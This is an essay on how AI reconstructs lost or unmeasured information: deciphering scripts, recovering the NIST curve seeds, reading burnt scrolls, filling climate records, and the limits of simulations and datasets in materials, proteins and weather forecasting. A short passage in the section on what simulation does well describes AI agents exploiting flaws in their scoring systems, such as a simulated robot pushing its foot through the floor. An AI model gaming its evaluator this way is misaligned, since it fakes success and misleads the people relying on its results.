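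AI has also made false solutions easier to produce. Jim Sanborn, an American sculptor, put a 97-character cipher on a sculpture at CIA headquarters. After people started sending him meaningless AI-generated solutions, claims reached the tens of thousands, and he began charging $50 for each submission. Sanborn could compare every claim with the answer, but when a cipher's author is dead, solvers have to rely on redundancy or other documents to check a solution.

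### Why an unknown language is harder

Linear A, the main script of Minoan Crete from about 1800 to 1450 BC, differs from an ordinary cipher because nobody knows the language it records. Shannon's formula assumes that the solver knows the language and can use its redundancy to rule out wrong keys.

Scholars can probably pronounce much of Linear A, because it shares many signs with a later script, Linear B, which Michael Ventris deciphered in 1952 as an early form of Greek. When scholars give the shared signs the same sounds, the words do not make sense as Greek, and nobody has convincingly matched them to another known language. Fewer than 10,000 Linear A signs survive, mostly in short lists of goods on clay tablets.

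Scholars have still worked out the meaning of a few words. Several lists end with a word they read as *ku-ro*, followed by a number that equals the sum of the numbers above it. The word almost certainly means "total", and scholars can check that reading against the sums. If a word occurs only twice, each time beside a sign for a jar, it could mean "oil" or "large", or it could be the name of the jar's owner.

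Even a related modern language may not be enough to decipher a script. The oracle bones of China's Shang dynasty record an early form of Chinese, and archaeologists have more than 150,000 fragments. AI Central's *Legible at Last* reports that about 3,000 of the 4,500 or more different characters remain undeciphered, mostly because they appear too rarely or on fragments that are too broken. AlphaOracle, an AI system, now proposes readings with evidence for each, but it cannot provide more examples of a rare character.

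Láng warns that methods for reading unknown languages can work "too easily". Someone who is free to choose a meaning for each sign and doesn't have to follow a grammar can turn a text into a prayer, a list of demons or a string of insults. An AI system could quickly produce a thousand such readings.

The Rohonc Codex, an illustrated manuscript in an unknown script, shows how solvers can overcome this problem. Gábor Tokai and Levente Király used its biblical pictures to identify the names of the four evangelists, then worked out other signs from their context. Meanings they derived from one part of the book made sense of other parts, and the numbers they read matched those in the Gospels, including five loaves and two fish. Láng finds the solution convincing, although its first publication had a mixed reception.

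Tokai and Király had a long manuscript and a known text to compare it with, but scholars of Linear A have neither. Finding a tablet with the same text in Linear A and Egyptian would probably help more than any improvement in AI.

### The origin of the curve seeds

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted several elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help secure much of the web. Each came with a 160-bit number called a seed. A hash function, which scrambles its input in a repeatable way, turned the seed into a number that helped define the curve. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a hidden weakness.

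The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty in 2023 for finding the origin of the seeds. The usual story was that Jerry Solinas, a mathematician at the agency, had made them by hashing English sentences. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that Solinas told a version of this story in 2015, involving a joke phrase, but could not supply evidence. He died in 2023.

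People who searched for the phrase would have recognised it immediately, because hashing it would have produced the seed. But they were looking for the wrong thing, and they also had roughly 10²⁷ sentences to try, because a 60-letter English sentence carries about 90 bits.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found the answer in under half an hour. Rather than pursue the phrase, the model compared the seeds with the output of 34 combinations of random number generators from the 1990s. It found that in several seeds the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero. The odds of this happening by chance were 1 in 5,810. The generator lrand48, common in the C programming language, produces this pattern because its outputs are only 31 bits long.

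The output of lrand48 only looks random. The generator keeps a 48-bit number, repeatedly multiplies it by one constant and adds another, and outputs part of the result. Anyone who knows the number at one moment can run the sequence forwards or backwards. Claude worked out the number from the published seeds, by trying possibilities for some curves and using a more advanced mathematical method for others, and then ran the generator back to its start.

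The starting values were clock times. Claude recovered ten of them, all between May 1997 and April 1998. For the widely used curve P-256, the generator started on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd candidate it produced.

The clock limited the possible origins to a number that an ordinary computer can search. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so allowing 10,000 candidates from each starting second gives about 3 × 10¹¹ possibilities. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports that the recovered starting points reproduce all 160 bits of each seed exactly. The chance that any wrong possibility would match a seed this way is less than 1 in 10³⁶, so the answer is practically certain, and Valsorda has confirmed it.

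If the agency had taken the seeds from electrical noise in a circuit, 160 bits would still have survived, but they would have contained no information about their origin.

Nobody has still explained the seed of another curve, B-163, or the starting points for calculations on P-256 and several other curves. It is also unclear why the program passed over candidate 876 for P-256, which seems to have met every requirement. Anthropic argues that such a simple procedure makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. This is reasonable, but the seeds alone cannot rule out a deliberate weakness, because someone could have run the program at many different times and kept the result they wanted.

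### Reading scrolls that nobody can open

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned hundreds of papyrus scrolls in a villa at Herculaneum into charcoal. Trying to unroll them tends to destroy them. X-ray scans can record the inside of a closed scroll, but the ink hardly shows up because, like the burnt papyrus, it is mostly carbon.

Researchers can't see the ink in a closed scroll, so they train a model on fragments from scrolls that people have already opened. The ink on these fragments is visible, so researchers can mark where it lies and train the model to find the same places in an X-ray scan. The model learns subtle differences that people tend to miss. For a closed scroll, software first traces the rolled-up sheet through the scan and flattens it, then the model marks the probable ink.

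In June 2026 the Vesuvius Challenge, a project that organises this work, announced that it had read the scroll PHerc. 1667 from beginning to end. According to AI Central, the scroll has 22 columns of Greek on 1.4 metres of papyrus. The text is a work of Stoic ethics, and its last surviving column names Aristocreon, a nephew of the philosopher Chrysippus. The same methods recovered the title of another scroll, Philodemus's *On Gods*, Book 8.

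A good way to check such a reading is to use an ink detector trained only to recognize ink, one small patch at a time. This detector cannot invent a sentence, so grammatical Greek that runs across many patches is strong evidence that the ink is real. A language model that suggests missing words relies instead on what Greek authors tend to write, so it is least reliable where an author wrote something unusual.

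Scans cannot recover text where the papyrus is gone. But hundreds of scrolls remain unopened, and reading their titles first would let scholars choose which to study.

### Filling gaps in temperature records

Researchers sometimes estimate a part of a record that is missing altogether from the parts around it. Monthly records of global temperature begin in 1850, but large areas have no readings for many of the early years. Christopher Kadow, David Hall and Uwe Ulbrich filled these gaps in *Artificial intelligence reconstructs missing climate information* (2020), using a technique that also repairs scratched photographs.

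Neural networks trained on complete temperature maps learned how the temperature in one region tends to vary with temperatures elsewhere. For instance, when the tropical Pacific is unusually warm, temperatures in other regions tend to change in characteristic ways. Some of the maps came from climate simulations, and others from a reanalysis, which combines a weather model with historical measurements.

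To test the networks, the researchers took complete maps, blanked out the places where the real record has gaps, and compared the networks' reconstructions with the originals. The typical error in a year's average global temperature was at most about 0.05 °C. In the real record, the networks restored the pattern of an El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, in July 1877, which other documents show took place.

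This result is impressive, but the maps used in the test came wholly or partly from models. The test therefore shows mainly that the networks can fill gaps in the kind of climate maps that models produce. If the models are wrong about how cold the Arctic became in the 1850s, the networks could be wrong in the same way and still score well. A small error in the global average can also hide larger local errors, because regions that are too warm offset regions that are too cold.

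Hiding real thermometer readings makes a stricter held-out test. Researchers in Groningen ran a similar test with the Dead Sea Scrolls. According to AI Central, they radiocarbon-dated 24 samples and trained a model, Enoch, to estimate dates from handwriting. When they gave it dated fragments without the dates, it was right 85% of the time.

Even this kind of test is possible only where the real answer is known. A researcher can hide the temperatures from Lyon and predict them from Geneva's, but good results there are little evidence that the method works for the interior of Antarctica in 1860, where nobody had a thermometer. People put weather stations near towns and ports, so places without readings also differ from places with them.

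When there are no temperature readings from anywhere for a period, a network can return only a month typical of its training data. Tests on later decades cannot show whether that month resembles the one that happened. Researchers then need other traces, such as tree rings, which respond to summer warmth but do not record daily temperatures.

### Generated replacements for lost recordings

On 20 June 1972, three days after the Watergate break-in, President Richard Nixon talked with his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. Someone later erased 18½ minutes of the tape of their conversation. Haldeman's handwritten notes survive and show that they discussed Watergate. In 2003 the US National Archives gave up trying to recover the erased words after tests with the technology of the time failed.

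An AI system could now generate a thousand versions of the 18½ minutes of conversation, in both men's voices and consistent with the notes. Nixon would order a crime in some versions and not in others, and listeners might find all of them convincing. The added detail would come from the system's priors, as it does in an AI-sharpened picture of the first moonwalk. If some faint signal remains on the tape, a better method might recover real words, as better methods recovered the colours of a dinosaur's tail. Researchers could test such a method on another tape after using the same kind of machine to erase known speech from it.

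Lost films often leave more traces. In 1942 the studio RKO cut more than 40 minutes from Orson Welles's *The Magnificent Ambersons* and later destroyed the footage. A detailed written record of a longer version survives, along with photographs. In 2025 the company behind Showrunner, an AI video service, announced that it would recreate the missing scenes.

The written record can show whether a recreated scene has the right dialogue, and the photographs whether the set looks right, but neither can show how long an actress paused before answering or how her face changed as she listened. In 1942 the studio sent a print of the longer version to Welles in Brazil, and people have looked for it ever since. If it turned up, it would provide the missing scenes and show which generated details were wrong.

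## What simulation can and cannot replace

Astronomers can work out where the Moon stood on a particular night in 500 BC, even if nobody wrote it down, by calculating backwards from later measurements using the law of gravity. AI systems can now write and run thousands of simulations like this. Whether a simulation can replace a missing measurement depends on what goes into it.

### What goes in and what comes out

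Suppose someone leaves a cup of coffee at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C and wants to know how warm it will be in half an hour. A simulation needs an equation, here Newton's rule that an object cools in proportion to how much hotter it is than its surroundings. It also needs the two temperatures as starting values and a parameter, the cooling rate, which for this cup might be 5% of the temperature difference per minute. Somebody had to measure this cup, or one like it, to get these numbers.

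Computers usually solve such equations approximately, in steps. The program calculates how fast the coffee is cooling at the start of each step, applies that rate to the whole step, and repeats. Ten-minute steps give a temperature of 27.5 °C after half an hour, while one-minute steps give 32.9 °C, close to the exact solution of 33.4 °C.

All of these answers follow from the inputs, so putting a saucer on the real cup will not change them.

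The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two checks that engineers distinguish. Verification tests whether a program solves its equations accurately enough, and validation tests whether those equations describe the real system well enough. Only validation requires measurements of the real system, such as the temperature of a cup of coffee.

These checks are hard to keep apart in practice. A programmer with only enough computing time for ten-minute steps could lower the cooling rate to 3.9%, and the prediction would match the thermometer because two errors cancel. Anyone who reused that rate with one-minute steps would get 38 °C. The encyclopedia reports the philosopher Eric Winsberg's argument that real simulations are full of such compromises. Climate models, for instance, use simplified formulas for clouds and other processes too small to represent directly, and some of the numbers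 in those formulas are chosen for practical reasons.

### How an experiment can contradict the experimenter

Philosophers disagree about whether experiments provide better evidence than simulations. Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, argues that experiments have more power to reveal something new. A mathematical model can surprise its builder, but the builder can in principle trace the surprise back to what went into the model. An experiment can also "confound" researchers by producing a result that their theory cannot explain.

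One of Morgan's examples is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each player earns more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Standard theory predicts that two self-interested players who meet once will betray each other, and a simulation of such players will show the same result. But real people often cooperate. They kept doing so as experimenters varied the design, and economists came to accept that the behaviour was real and needed explaining.

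An experiment can contradict a theory only if it allows results the theory does not predict. If the rules had forced the players to act as the theory predicted, the experiment could not have contradicted it.

Morgan thinks experiments support stronger conclusions partly because they use the same material as the world, such as real people making real decisions. Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, also defends experiments but rejects this explanation. Lavender jadeite is a better guide to the density of green jadeite than green nephrite is, even though green nephrite looks more like it. The sample and the thing of interest need to belong to a kind whose members share the property that determines the answer, but researchers do not need to know what that property is.

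Roush's best example is a 1909 experiment by Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden. They fired alpha particles, which are helium atoms stripped of their electrons, at very thin gold foil and recorded where the particles went. Physicists knew the mass and charge of an alpha particle, but not how positive charge was arranged inside an atom. According to the leading theory, it was spread evenly.

Anyone simulating Geiger and Marsden's gold foil experiment with the knowledge of the time would have had to assume how mass and charge were arranged inside the atom, and that assumption would have largely determined the result. Geiger and Marsden did not have to assume an arrangement because they used real gold. A few of the alpha particles they fired at it bounced almost straight back, which Ernest Rutherford explained in 1911 by proposing that atoms have a tiny, dense nucleus.

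The result did not immediately rule out the older theory, which could still explain the rebounds if atoms were extremely small, and nobody had yet measured their radius. But any theory of the atom now had to explain the rebounds, whereas a simulation would have shown physicists only the consequences of one theory.

Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, gives a similar example. Michael Faraday discovered by experiment that a changing magnetic field can drive an electric current, decades before James Clerk Maxwell wrote the equations that describe this effect. A program based on the physics Faraday had learned would have left it out.

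Roush claims that if an experimenter and a simulator start with equal skill and the same knowledge, the experiment is better only when something unknown helps determine the answer. Otherwise, a good simulation is just as reliable. It is hard to know which case applies, but an experiment can help by showing whether the simulation gets the answer right.

### When a simulation is better evidence

In *Does matter really matter?*, Parker (2009) questions how important it is for an experiment to use the same material as the thing it is meant to explain. The best example is weather forecasting. A laboratory tank of air and water contains the same materials as the atmosphere, but a computer forecast is a better way to find out whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow.

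Roush replies that this compares a good simulation with a poor experiment, and that an experiment on a duplicate Earth would be better than any forecast. This is true, but forecasters have to choose among methods they can use. Parke argued in 2014 that people should stop ranking evidence by whether it came from an experiment or a simulation, because neither is better in general. That seems right for the choices scientists usually face, but Roush is right about what a simulation lacks when an important factor is unknown.

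In a later paper, *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation* (2020), Parker explains that a simulation result is evidence because it indicates that other evidence exists. In the same way, a patient whose pathologist says a tumour is benign has good evidence for this without seeing the tissue. A forecast of 22 °C is evidence that instruments have collected readings which, given the laws of physics, point to about 22 °C.

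Someone who reads the forecast can therefore learn something new about tomorrow, even though the computer made no observations, because few people could work out what the readings and the physics imply.

According to Singh (2022), in *Models, Measurement, and Simulation*, the philosopher Margaret Morrison went further and held that simulations can have the same status as experimental measurements, because models act as measuring instruments in both. The strongest example comes from particle physics, where much of what physicists call experiment consists of adjusting parameters in a model and comparing values after a detector has recorded its signals. Dismissing simulation because it works this way would mean dismissing much of experimental physics too.

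Morrison was right that measurement relies on models. Even an ear thermometer needs a formula. But if gravity were 1% stronger, a real pendulum would swing faster whatever the experimenter expected, while a simulated one would keep using the value somebody had typed in. Likewise, a particle detector's readings depend on how particles actually behave, unlike the results of a simulated collision, however much modelling physicists do afterwards.

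Some results mix measurement and simulation. A reanalysis, like the one that helped train networks to fill gaps in temperature records, is close to a measurement where there were many weather stations, but mostly a simulation in the middle of an ocean that no ship crossed that month.

Winsberg accepts that people can build simulations only because of what they have already learned from observation and experiment, but denies that this makes today's simulations inferior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues persuasively, for example, that a simulation of the solar system represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could. This is clearly true for the next eclipse, but the best evidence for the orbits of 200 million years ago comes from ancient sediment.

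### Orbits that no computer can trace back

The planets pull on each other, and over millions of years these small pulls make their motion chaotic, which means that tiny differences in their positions grow exponentially. For Earth, an error grows about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of d metres in its position today therefore becomes, after calculating back T million years, roughly

d × 10^(T/10) metres

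An error of 15 metres grows to only 150 metres after 10 million years, but after 100 million years it reaches 150 million kilometres, the distance from Earth to the Sun.

Better measurements help little, because making Earth's starting position ten times more accurate extends the calculation by only 10 million years. A 15-metre error in Earth's position today limits how accurately astronomers can calculate its position 100 million years ago. To match that accuracy for 200 million years ago, they would need to measure today's position to within 1.5 nanometres.

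The astronomer Jacques Laskar and colleagues calculated in 2011 that close encounters between asteroids make the paths of Ceres and Vesta unpredictable beyond about half a million years. Because both asteroids pull on the planets, the team concluded that nobody would be able to calculate precisely how the shape of Earth's orbit changed more than about 60 million years ago.

The equations can be solved backwards in time as well as forwards, but reconstructing the past this way would require more precise measurements of the present than any instrument can make. A faster computer would not help, because it would start from the same rounded numbers.

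Rocks contain some of what the calculations cannot recover. Earth's orbit slowly alternates between nearly circular and slightly oval, which changes how much sunlight each season brings. More than 200 million years ago, large tropical lakes in what is now New Jersey deepened and shrank with these changes, leaving dark mud when the water was deep and red mud in dry periods.

Olsen, Laskar and colleagues studied this record in *Mapping Solar System chaos with the Geological Orrery* (2019). They used drill cores from New Jersey and Arizona with layers between 223 and 199 million years old. They converted depth into time using a 405,000-year cycle in Earth's orbit caused by Venus and Jupiter. This cycle has stayed almost constant because Jupiter is so massive. Radioactive dating of zircon crystals gave an independent check on the ages.

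The team used this clock to measure how long the other cycles in the mud had lasted. One cycle, which comes from the interaction between Earth and Mars, takes about 2.4 million years today but took only about 1.75 million years then. The team used such cycles to work out how fast the orbits of the inner planets had been turning. One existing simulation matched the results closely, but the researchers warned that this did not prove the simulation correct.

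In *Solar System chaos and the Paleocene–Eocene boundary age constrained by geology and astronomy* (2019), Zeebe and Lourens used rocks to choose between simulations of Earth's orbit. The simulations all fit the planets' present positions and agree for roughly the last 50 million years, but they diverge further back. Zeebe and Lourens compared them with colour changes in sediment from the South Atlantic floor, and one new solution matched the layers from 58 to 53 million years ago very well.

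The matching solution then helped them date the layers and place the start of the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, a sudden global warming, at 56.01 million years ago, give or take 50,000 years. Such a precise date required both the simulation and the sediment.

The rocks record how the shape of Earth's orbit changed over thousands of years, but not which side of the Sun Earth was on at a given moment. Unless another trace turns up, that position can't be recovered for the age of the early dinosaurs. A missing stretch of sediment could also make a cycle look shorter than it was.

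Most of these simulations treat the solar system as if no other stars existed. Kaib and Raymond (2024), in *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate and the Solar System's Orbital Evolution*, added nearby stars and found that the period over which anyone can confidently calculate Earth's orbit shrinks by about another 10%. A star called HD 7977 passed the Sun about 2.8 million years ago. In simulations where it came exceptionally close, Earth's orbit before about 50 million years ago could follow courses that did not appear in simulations without the star.

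Zeebe and Hernandez disagreed in *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions over the past 56 million years* (2025), pointing out that the earlier simulations had omitted the Moon and the slight flattening of the Sun. When they included both, they found no noticeable effect from passing stars over that period in more than 400 simulations. Their result is probably more reliable because their model is more complete. Conclusions about the distant past can therefore depend on what modellers leave out, even when they agree about the law of gravity.

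### Errors in the measurements behind a simulation

Researchers often test simulations against old measurements, which can themselves be wrong. The United States carried out 210 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1945 and 1962 and filmed them with high-speed cameras. After a treaty banned such tests in 1963, physicists relied on simulations they had checked against measurements taken from the films, according to Scientific American's *Blasts from the Past*.

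Analysts in the 1950s and 1960s had made those measurements by projecting single frames onto a grid and judging sizes by eye. Decades later the physicist Greg Spriggs and a small team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory scanned some of the films and measured them again. *Physicist declassifies rescued nuclear test films* (2017) reports that some of the published values were off by 20% or 30%.

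A simulation adjusted to fit a wrong value inherits the error. Suppose a runner's watch overstates every distance by 20%, and a coach uses its readings to model the runner's progress. The model may predict the watch's next reading well, but it will overestimate how far the runner can go. Comparing the model with more readings from the same watch will make the coach more confident without revealing the error.

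An accurate simulation can also look wrong against a bad measurement, and researchers may then change it to match. More computing power does not help in either case. The nuclear physicists could find the errors because the original films still existed and they could locate notes on where each camera had stood and how fast it ran.

About 10,000 of the films were decomposing in vaults around the country, and many were close to being lost. By March 2017 the team had found about 6,500 and reanalysed 400 to 500. Software could work out a camera's true speed in about five minutes, compared with up to eight hours by hand, but no software can take measurements from a film that has rotted away.

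### Training AI on simulated materials

Simulations can provide training data for AI. Making a new plastic and measuring its properties takes a lot of laboratory work, whereas a computer can estimate the same properties by simulating the plastic's atoms. Researchers can train a model on many simulated materials and then adjust it with a few real measurements, a method called simulation-to-real transfer.

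Minami, Hayashi and colleagues tested the limits of this method in *Scaling Law of Sim2Real transfer learning in expanding computational materials databases* (2025). They simulated about 70,000 polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, with around 10,000 atoms in each simulation. They had real measurements for far fewer polymers: 607 for density, 234 for refractive index (how strongly a material bends light), 104 for heat capacity and 39 for thermal conductivity. In each trial, they adjusted the model with 80% of the real data and tested it on the rest.

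Models pretrained on simulated data made clearly smaller errors than models trained on the real data alone. The larger database in *Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications* (2025) gave the same result for all 13 properties with both simulated and experimental data.

The researchers described how the error depends on the amount of data with the formula

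R(n, m) = (A n^(−α) + B) m^(−β) + ε

Here n is the number of simulated materials, m is the number of real ones, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers estimate from the results. As n grows, the term with A shrinks towards zero. If m stays the same, the error then approaches a floor,

C = B m^(−β) + ε

which the researchers call the transfer gap. More simulations cannot lower it. More real measurements can shrink the part that contains B, but not ε.

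Heat capacity is an example of how such a floor can arise. The simulations ignored quantum effects, so their values were much too high, and another million simulations would have the same fault. Real measurements show the size of the error. A handful of measurements would be enough to correct it if it were the same for every polymer, but the model needs many more if the error varies in complicated ways from one polymer to another.

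In the experiments, the error for heat capacity fell steadily up to about 10,000 simulated polymers, then more slowly. The error for thermal conductivity stopped falling at about the same point. The researchers think random differences in how the simulated atoms were first arranged also contributed.

For density, they estimated all the constants in the formula. The table shows what those estimates imply for a model that starts with about 71,000 simulated polymers and 601 real ones.

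| Change in the data | Predicted change in error |
|---|---|
| Ten times as many simulations | 3% lower |
| Unlimited simulations | 6% lower |
| Ten times as many real measurements | 5% lower |
| Unlimited real measurements | 13% lower |

Even unlimited data of both kinds would leave 87% of the present error. Some of this error may arise because the model receives only the chemical structure of a polymer's repeating unit, while real samples with the same unit can differ in how they were made.

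The height of the floor is quite uncertain. When Minami and colleagues varied only the number of simulations, they estimated a floor near zero for both density and refractive index. For refractive index, however, the error falls so slowly that halving it would take about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many simulations, so nobody could get close to that floor in practice.

According to the same formula, one more real measurement would reduce the error as much as 221 more simulations at the current size of the density data. For a second problem, predicting how well polymers mix with solvents, the researchers estimated that one measurement was equivalent to 109 simulations. These ratios depend on how much data is already available. With ten times as many simulated polymers, one real density measurement would be equivalent to about 3,200 simulations, because each further simulation would reduce the error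 so little.

Another of the team's tests shows why some training data transfer better than others. The team trained a model on the measured thermal conductivity of inorganic materials and then adjusted it to predict electrical conductivity. In metals, electrons carry both heat and current, so the two properties are closely related. Adding more thermal conductivity data steadily improved the predictions for materials that follow this relationship, but did not help with those that depart from it most.

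### What simulation does well

Simulations are especially useful for ruling out candidates. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 possible materials would work, and a simulation correctly accepts 90% of these but wrongly accepts 5% of the others. That leaves 90 good materials and 495 bad ones. The laboratory then tests 585 materials instead of 10,000, and about 15% of them work instead of 1%. The laboratory will miss the ten good materials that the simulation rejected unless it also tests some of the rejects.

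Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations as filters like this, but warn against treating them as equivalent to experiments. AI agents are good at finding flaws in whatever system scores them. For example, an agent designing a walking robot in a simulator may find that the robot moves faster if it pushes its foot slightly through the floor. The better the agent is at searching, the more likely it is to find such a flaw, so a very high simulated score can be a reason for suspicion.

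Filtering also leaves a lot of laboratory work. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and that outside researchers had made 736 of them. These figures don't give a success rate, because laboratories have tried to make only a small share of the predicted structures.

Simulations can also help researchers choose experiments. If two theories make the same prediction under most conditions, a computer can search for the conditions where they differ. For the gold foil experiment, comparing calculations for charge spread through the atom with calculations for charge packed into a nucleus would have shown that researchers should look for particles bouncing backwards. Physicists also simulate colliding black holes to learn what the resulting gravitational waves, which are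 faint ripples in space, should look like. They then search for matching patterns in noisy detector signals. They might miss a wave without the simulations, but they still need the detector data to show that one arrived.

Simulations can make excellent predictions where experiments have tested the underlying theory well, and they can show details that instruments miss. Roush describes simulations of protein folding that follow individual atoms through stages too brief for current experiments to capture. Researchers have some reason to trust the simulated stages because the simulations also predict things they can measure, such as how quickly a protein folds and its final shape.

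A model's accurate predictions are weaker evidence that it will handle new cases when it isn't based on a tested theory. Channing and Ghosh describe an AI model that accurately predicted the paths of planets, although the forces it had learned did not match Newton's law of gravitation. Engineers can use that law to plan a flight past a moon that no spacecraft has visited. They would have much less reason to trust the AI model there, because its success with familiar orbits does not show that it could handle a new one.

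## What AI systems have learned from large and small scientific datasets

An AI model that learns from examples can fail for different reasons. Suppose a shoe shop wants to predict customers' shoe sizes from their heights. Records of ten customers may be too few. Ten thousand records may be biased, for instance if the shop stocks no large sizes and staff record only people who bought something. If the shop has served only adults, it has no relevant examples for predicting a child's size. More records of the same sort would help when there are too few, but they would not correct the bias or help predict children's sizes.

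Scientific fields have these problems to very different degrees.

### Protein structure

A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape can take months or years. In the most common method, biologists grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it and work out where the atoms are from the pattern the rays make. They deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. Measuring them again would cost about $17 billion, at a commonly quoted $100,000 each.

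Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on this archive. In a 2020 contest, competitors predicted structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold2's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was less than the width of a carbon atom.

AlphaFold2 also relied on a much larger collection of amino acid sequences, which are far cheaper to obtain than structures. The first protein atlas, published in 1965, contained the 65 sequences then known, according to Microsoft. One database now lists more than 250 million. These sequences contain hints about shape. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes too, so positions that change together across many species are probably close together in the fold. AlphaFold2 learned from the measured structures how to turn such hints into a shape.

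Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, retrained a copy of AlphaFold2 to see how many structures it needed. With 10,000 protein chains chosen at random, 7.6% of the full set, it became almost as accurate as with all of them. It also performed well when they removed nearly all the examples of one of the main local structures, such as spiral helices. The other measurements were still useful, because the random sample was varied only because the archive was, and the copy still had millions of sequences to compare. But the result suggests that the archive covered the common folds several times over.

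Predictions are less accurate where this coverage ends. AlphaFold2 is much less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. It also has trouble with proteins that switch between two shapes, because the archive often contains only one of them. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) generated more than 280,000 predictions for such proteins with several versions of AlphaFold. The predictions succeeded for 35% of the proteins that were probably in the training data. For seven proteins outside the training data, a similar number of attempts produced only one success.

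Biologists know much less about what proteins do. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* notes that experiments have established a function for fewer than 0.1% of those 250 million sequences. Queen, Calef and Zitnik (2024) write in *ProCyon* that structure prediction is well advanced, but predicting a protein's biological role is an open challenge.

Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) reports that Biohub, a research institute, released 1.1 billion predicted protein structures in May. That is thousands of times as many as laboratories have measured. The predictions are useful for choosing what to study, but a model trained on them will also learn their errors.

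### Protein designs from a general-purpose model

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed that these general-purpose models can design proteins using reasoning and ordinary code. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed shapes for minibinders, small proteins that attach to a target. A specialised model then proposed amino acid sequences for these shapes, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make.

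OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested the proteins. The table uses counts from Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

| What GPT-6.2 designed | Tested | Bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New minibinder shapes for five targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| New sequences for known minibinders of MDM2 | 88 | 75 | 85% |
| New sequences for known minibinders of VEGF-A | 42 | 26 | 62% |
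| New sequences for known minibinders of PD-1 | 59 | 8 | 14% |
| New sequences for three unpublished shapes | 107 | 14 | 13% |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| New versions of fragments from five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The model mostly did better when it started from a protein already known to work. When it redesigned an antibody, for example, researchers had already shown that a very similar protein could attach to the target. But the targets also differ in difficulty, as the gap between MDM2 and PD-1 suggests, so the table can't show how much starting from a known protein helped.

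An 11% success rate is useful because it gives a laboratory that tests 20 designs about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. The laboratory would probably need to test many more for a hard target such as TrkA, for which only one design worked. But specialised models had already helped pick these 322 candidates as promising, and nobody knew which 35 would bind until Onava tested them. Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine, which must have the right effect in the body without doing harm.

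Some scientists suspect that the models partly reproduce protein data from their training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. The results for the unpublished shapes are evidence against simple copying. For one of these shapes, GPT-6.2 proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both appeared to bind. Still, the training data may have included similar proteins. OpenAI has not disclosed which biological data it used, so researchers can't tell how far the model went beyond its training examples.

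### Weather forecasts and storms missing from the record

AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, which combines past measurements with simulation. The most widely used one, ERA5, gives the hourly state of the whole atmosphere on a grid with points about 30 kilometres apart. A model learns to predict the state six hours later. To make a ten-day forecast, it predicts forty times in a row, using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

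AI systems trained on large datasets can forecast ordinary weather very well. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained Google DeepMind's GraphCast on 39 years of historical weather data from ERA5 (*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, 2023). GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether an AI model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained separate copies of a model called FourCastNet on data recorded every six hours from 1979 to 2015. This provides about 54,000 snapshots, but very few contain the strongest storms. One copy was trained on all the data, and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5 (sustained winds of at least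 178 km/h). They then tested both on forecasting Category 5 storms (at least 252 km/h) from 2018 to 2023.

The copy trained without any strong storms underestimated the Category 5 storms. It predicted that a storm was coming, but typically one of about Category 2. Yet the two copies forecast global weather about equally well overall, so a forecaster who checked only the usual accuracy scores would have missed the problem.

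Sun and colleagues also trained copies of the model after removing strong storms from the training data for only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These copies had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that region, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This surprised the researchers because the input data implicitly reveal the region, so a model could have learned a separate pattern for each ocean.

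Learning across regions makes a short record much more useful. Suppose each stretch of coast has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being hit by a storm of a certain strength. The chance that a 37-year record contains such a hit for one particular stretch is

1 − 0.999³⁷ ≈ 3.6%

If storms strike 100 stretches of coast independently, the chance that the record contains at least one hit is 1 − 0.999³⁷⁰⁰, or about 97.5%. A model that can apply what it learns on one coast to another will therefore usually have an example to learn from. It will still have no example of a storm stronger than any that struck anywhere during the record, and such storms may become a practical concern as the oceans warm.

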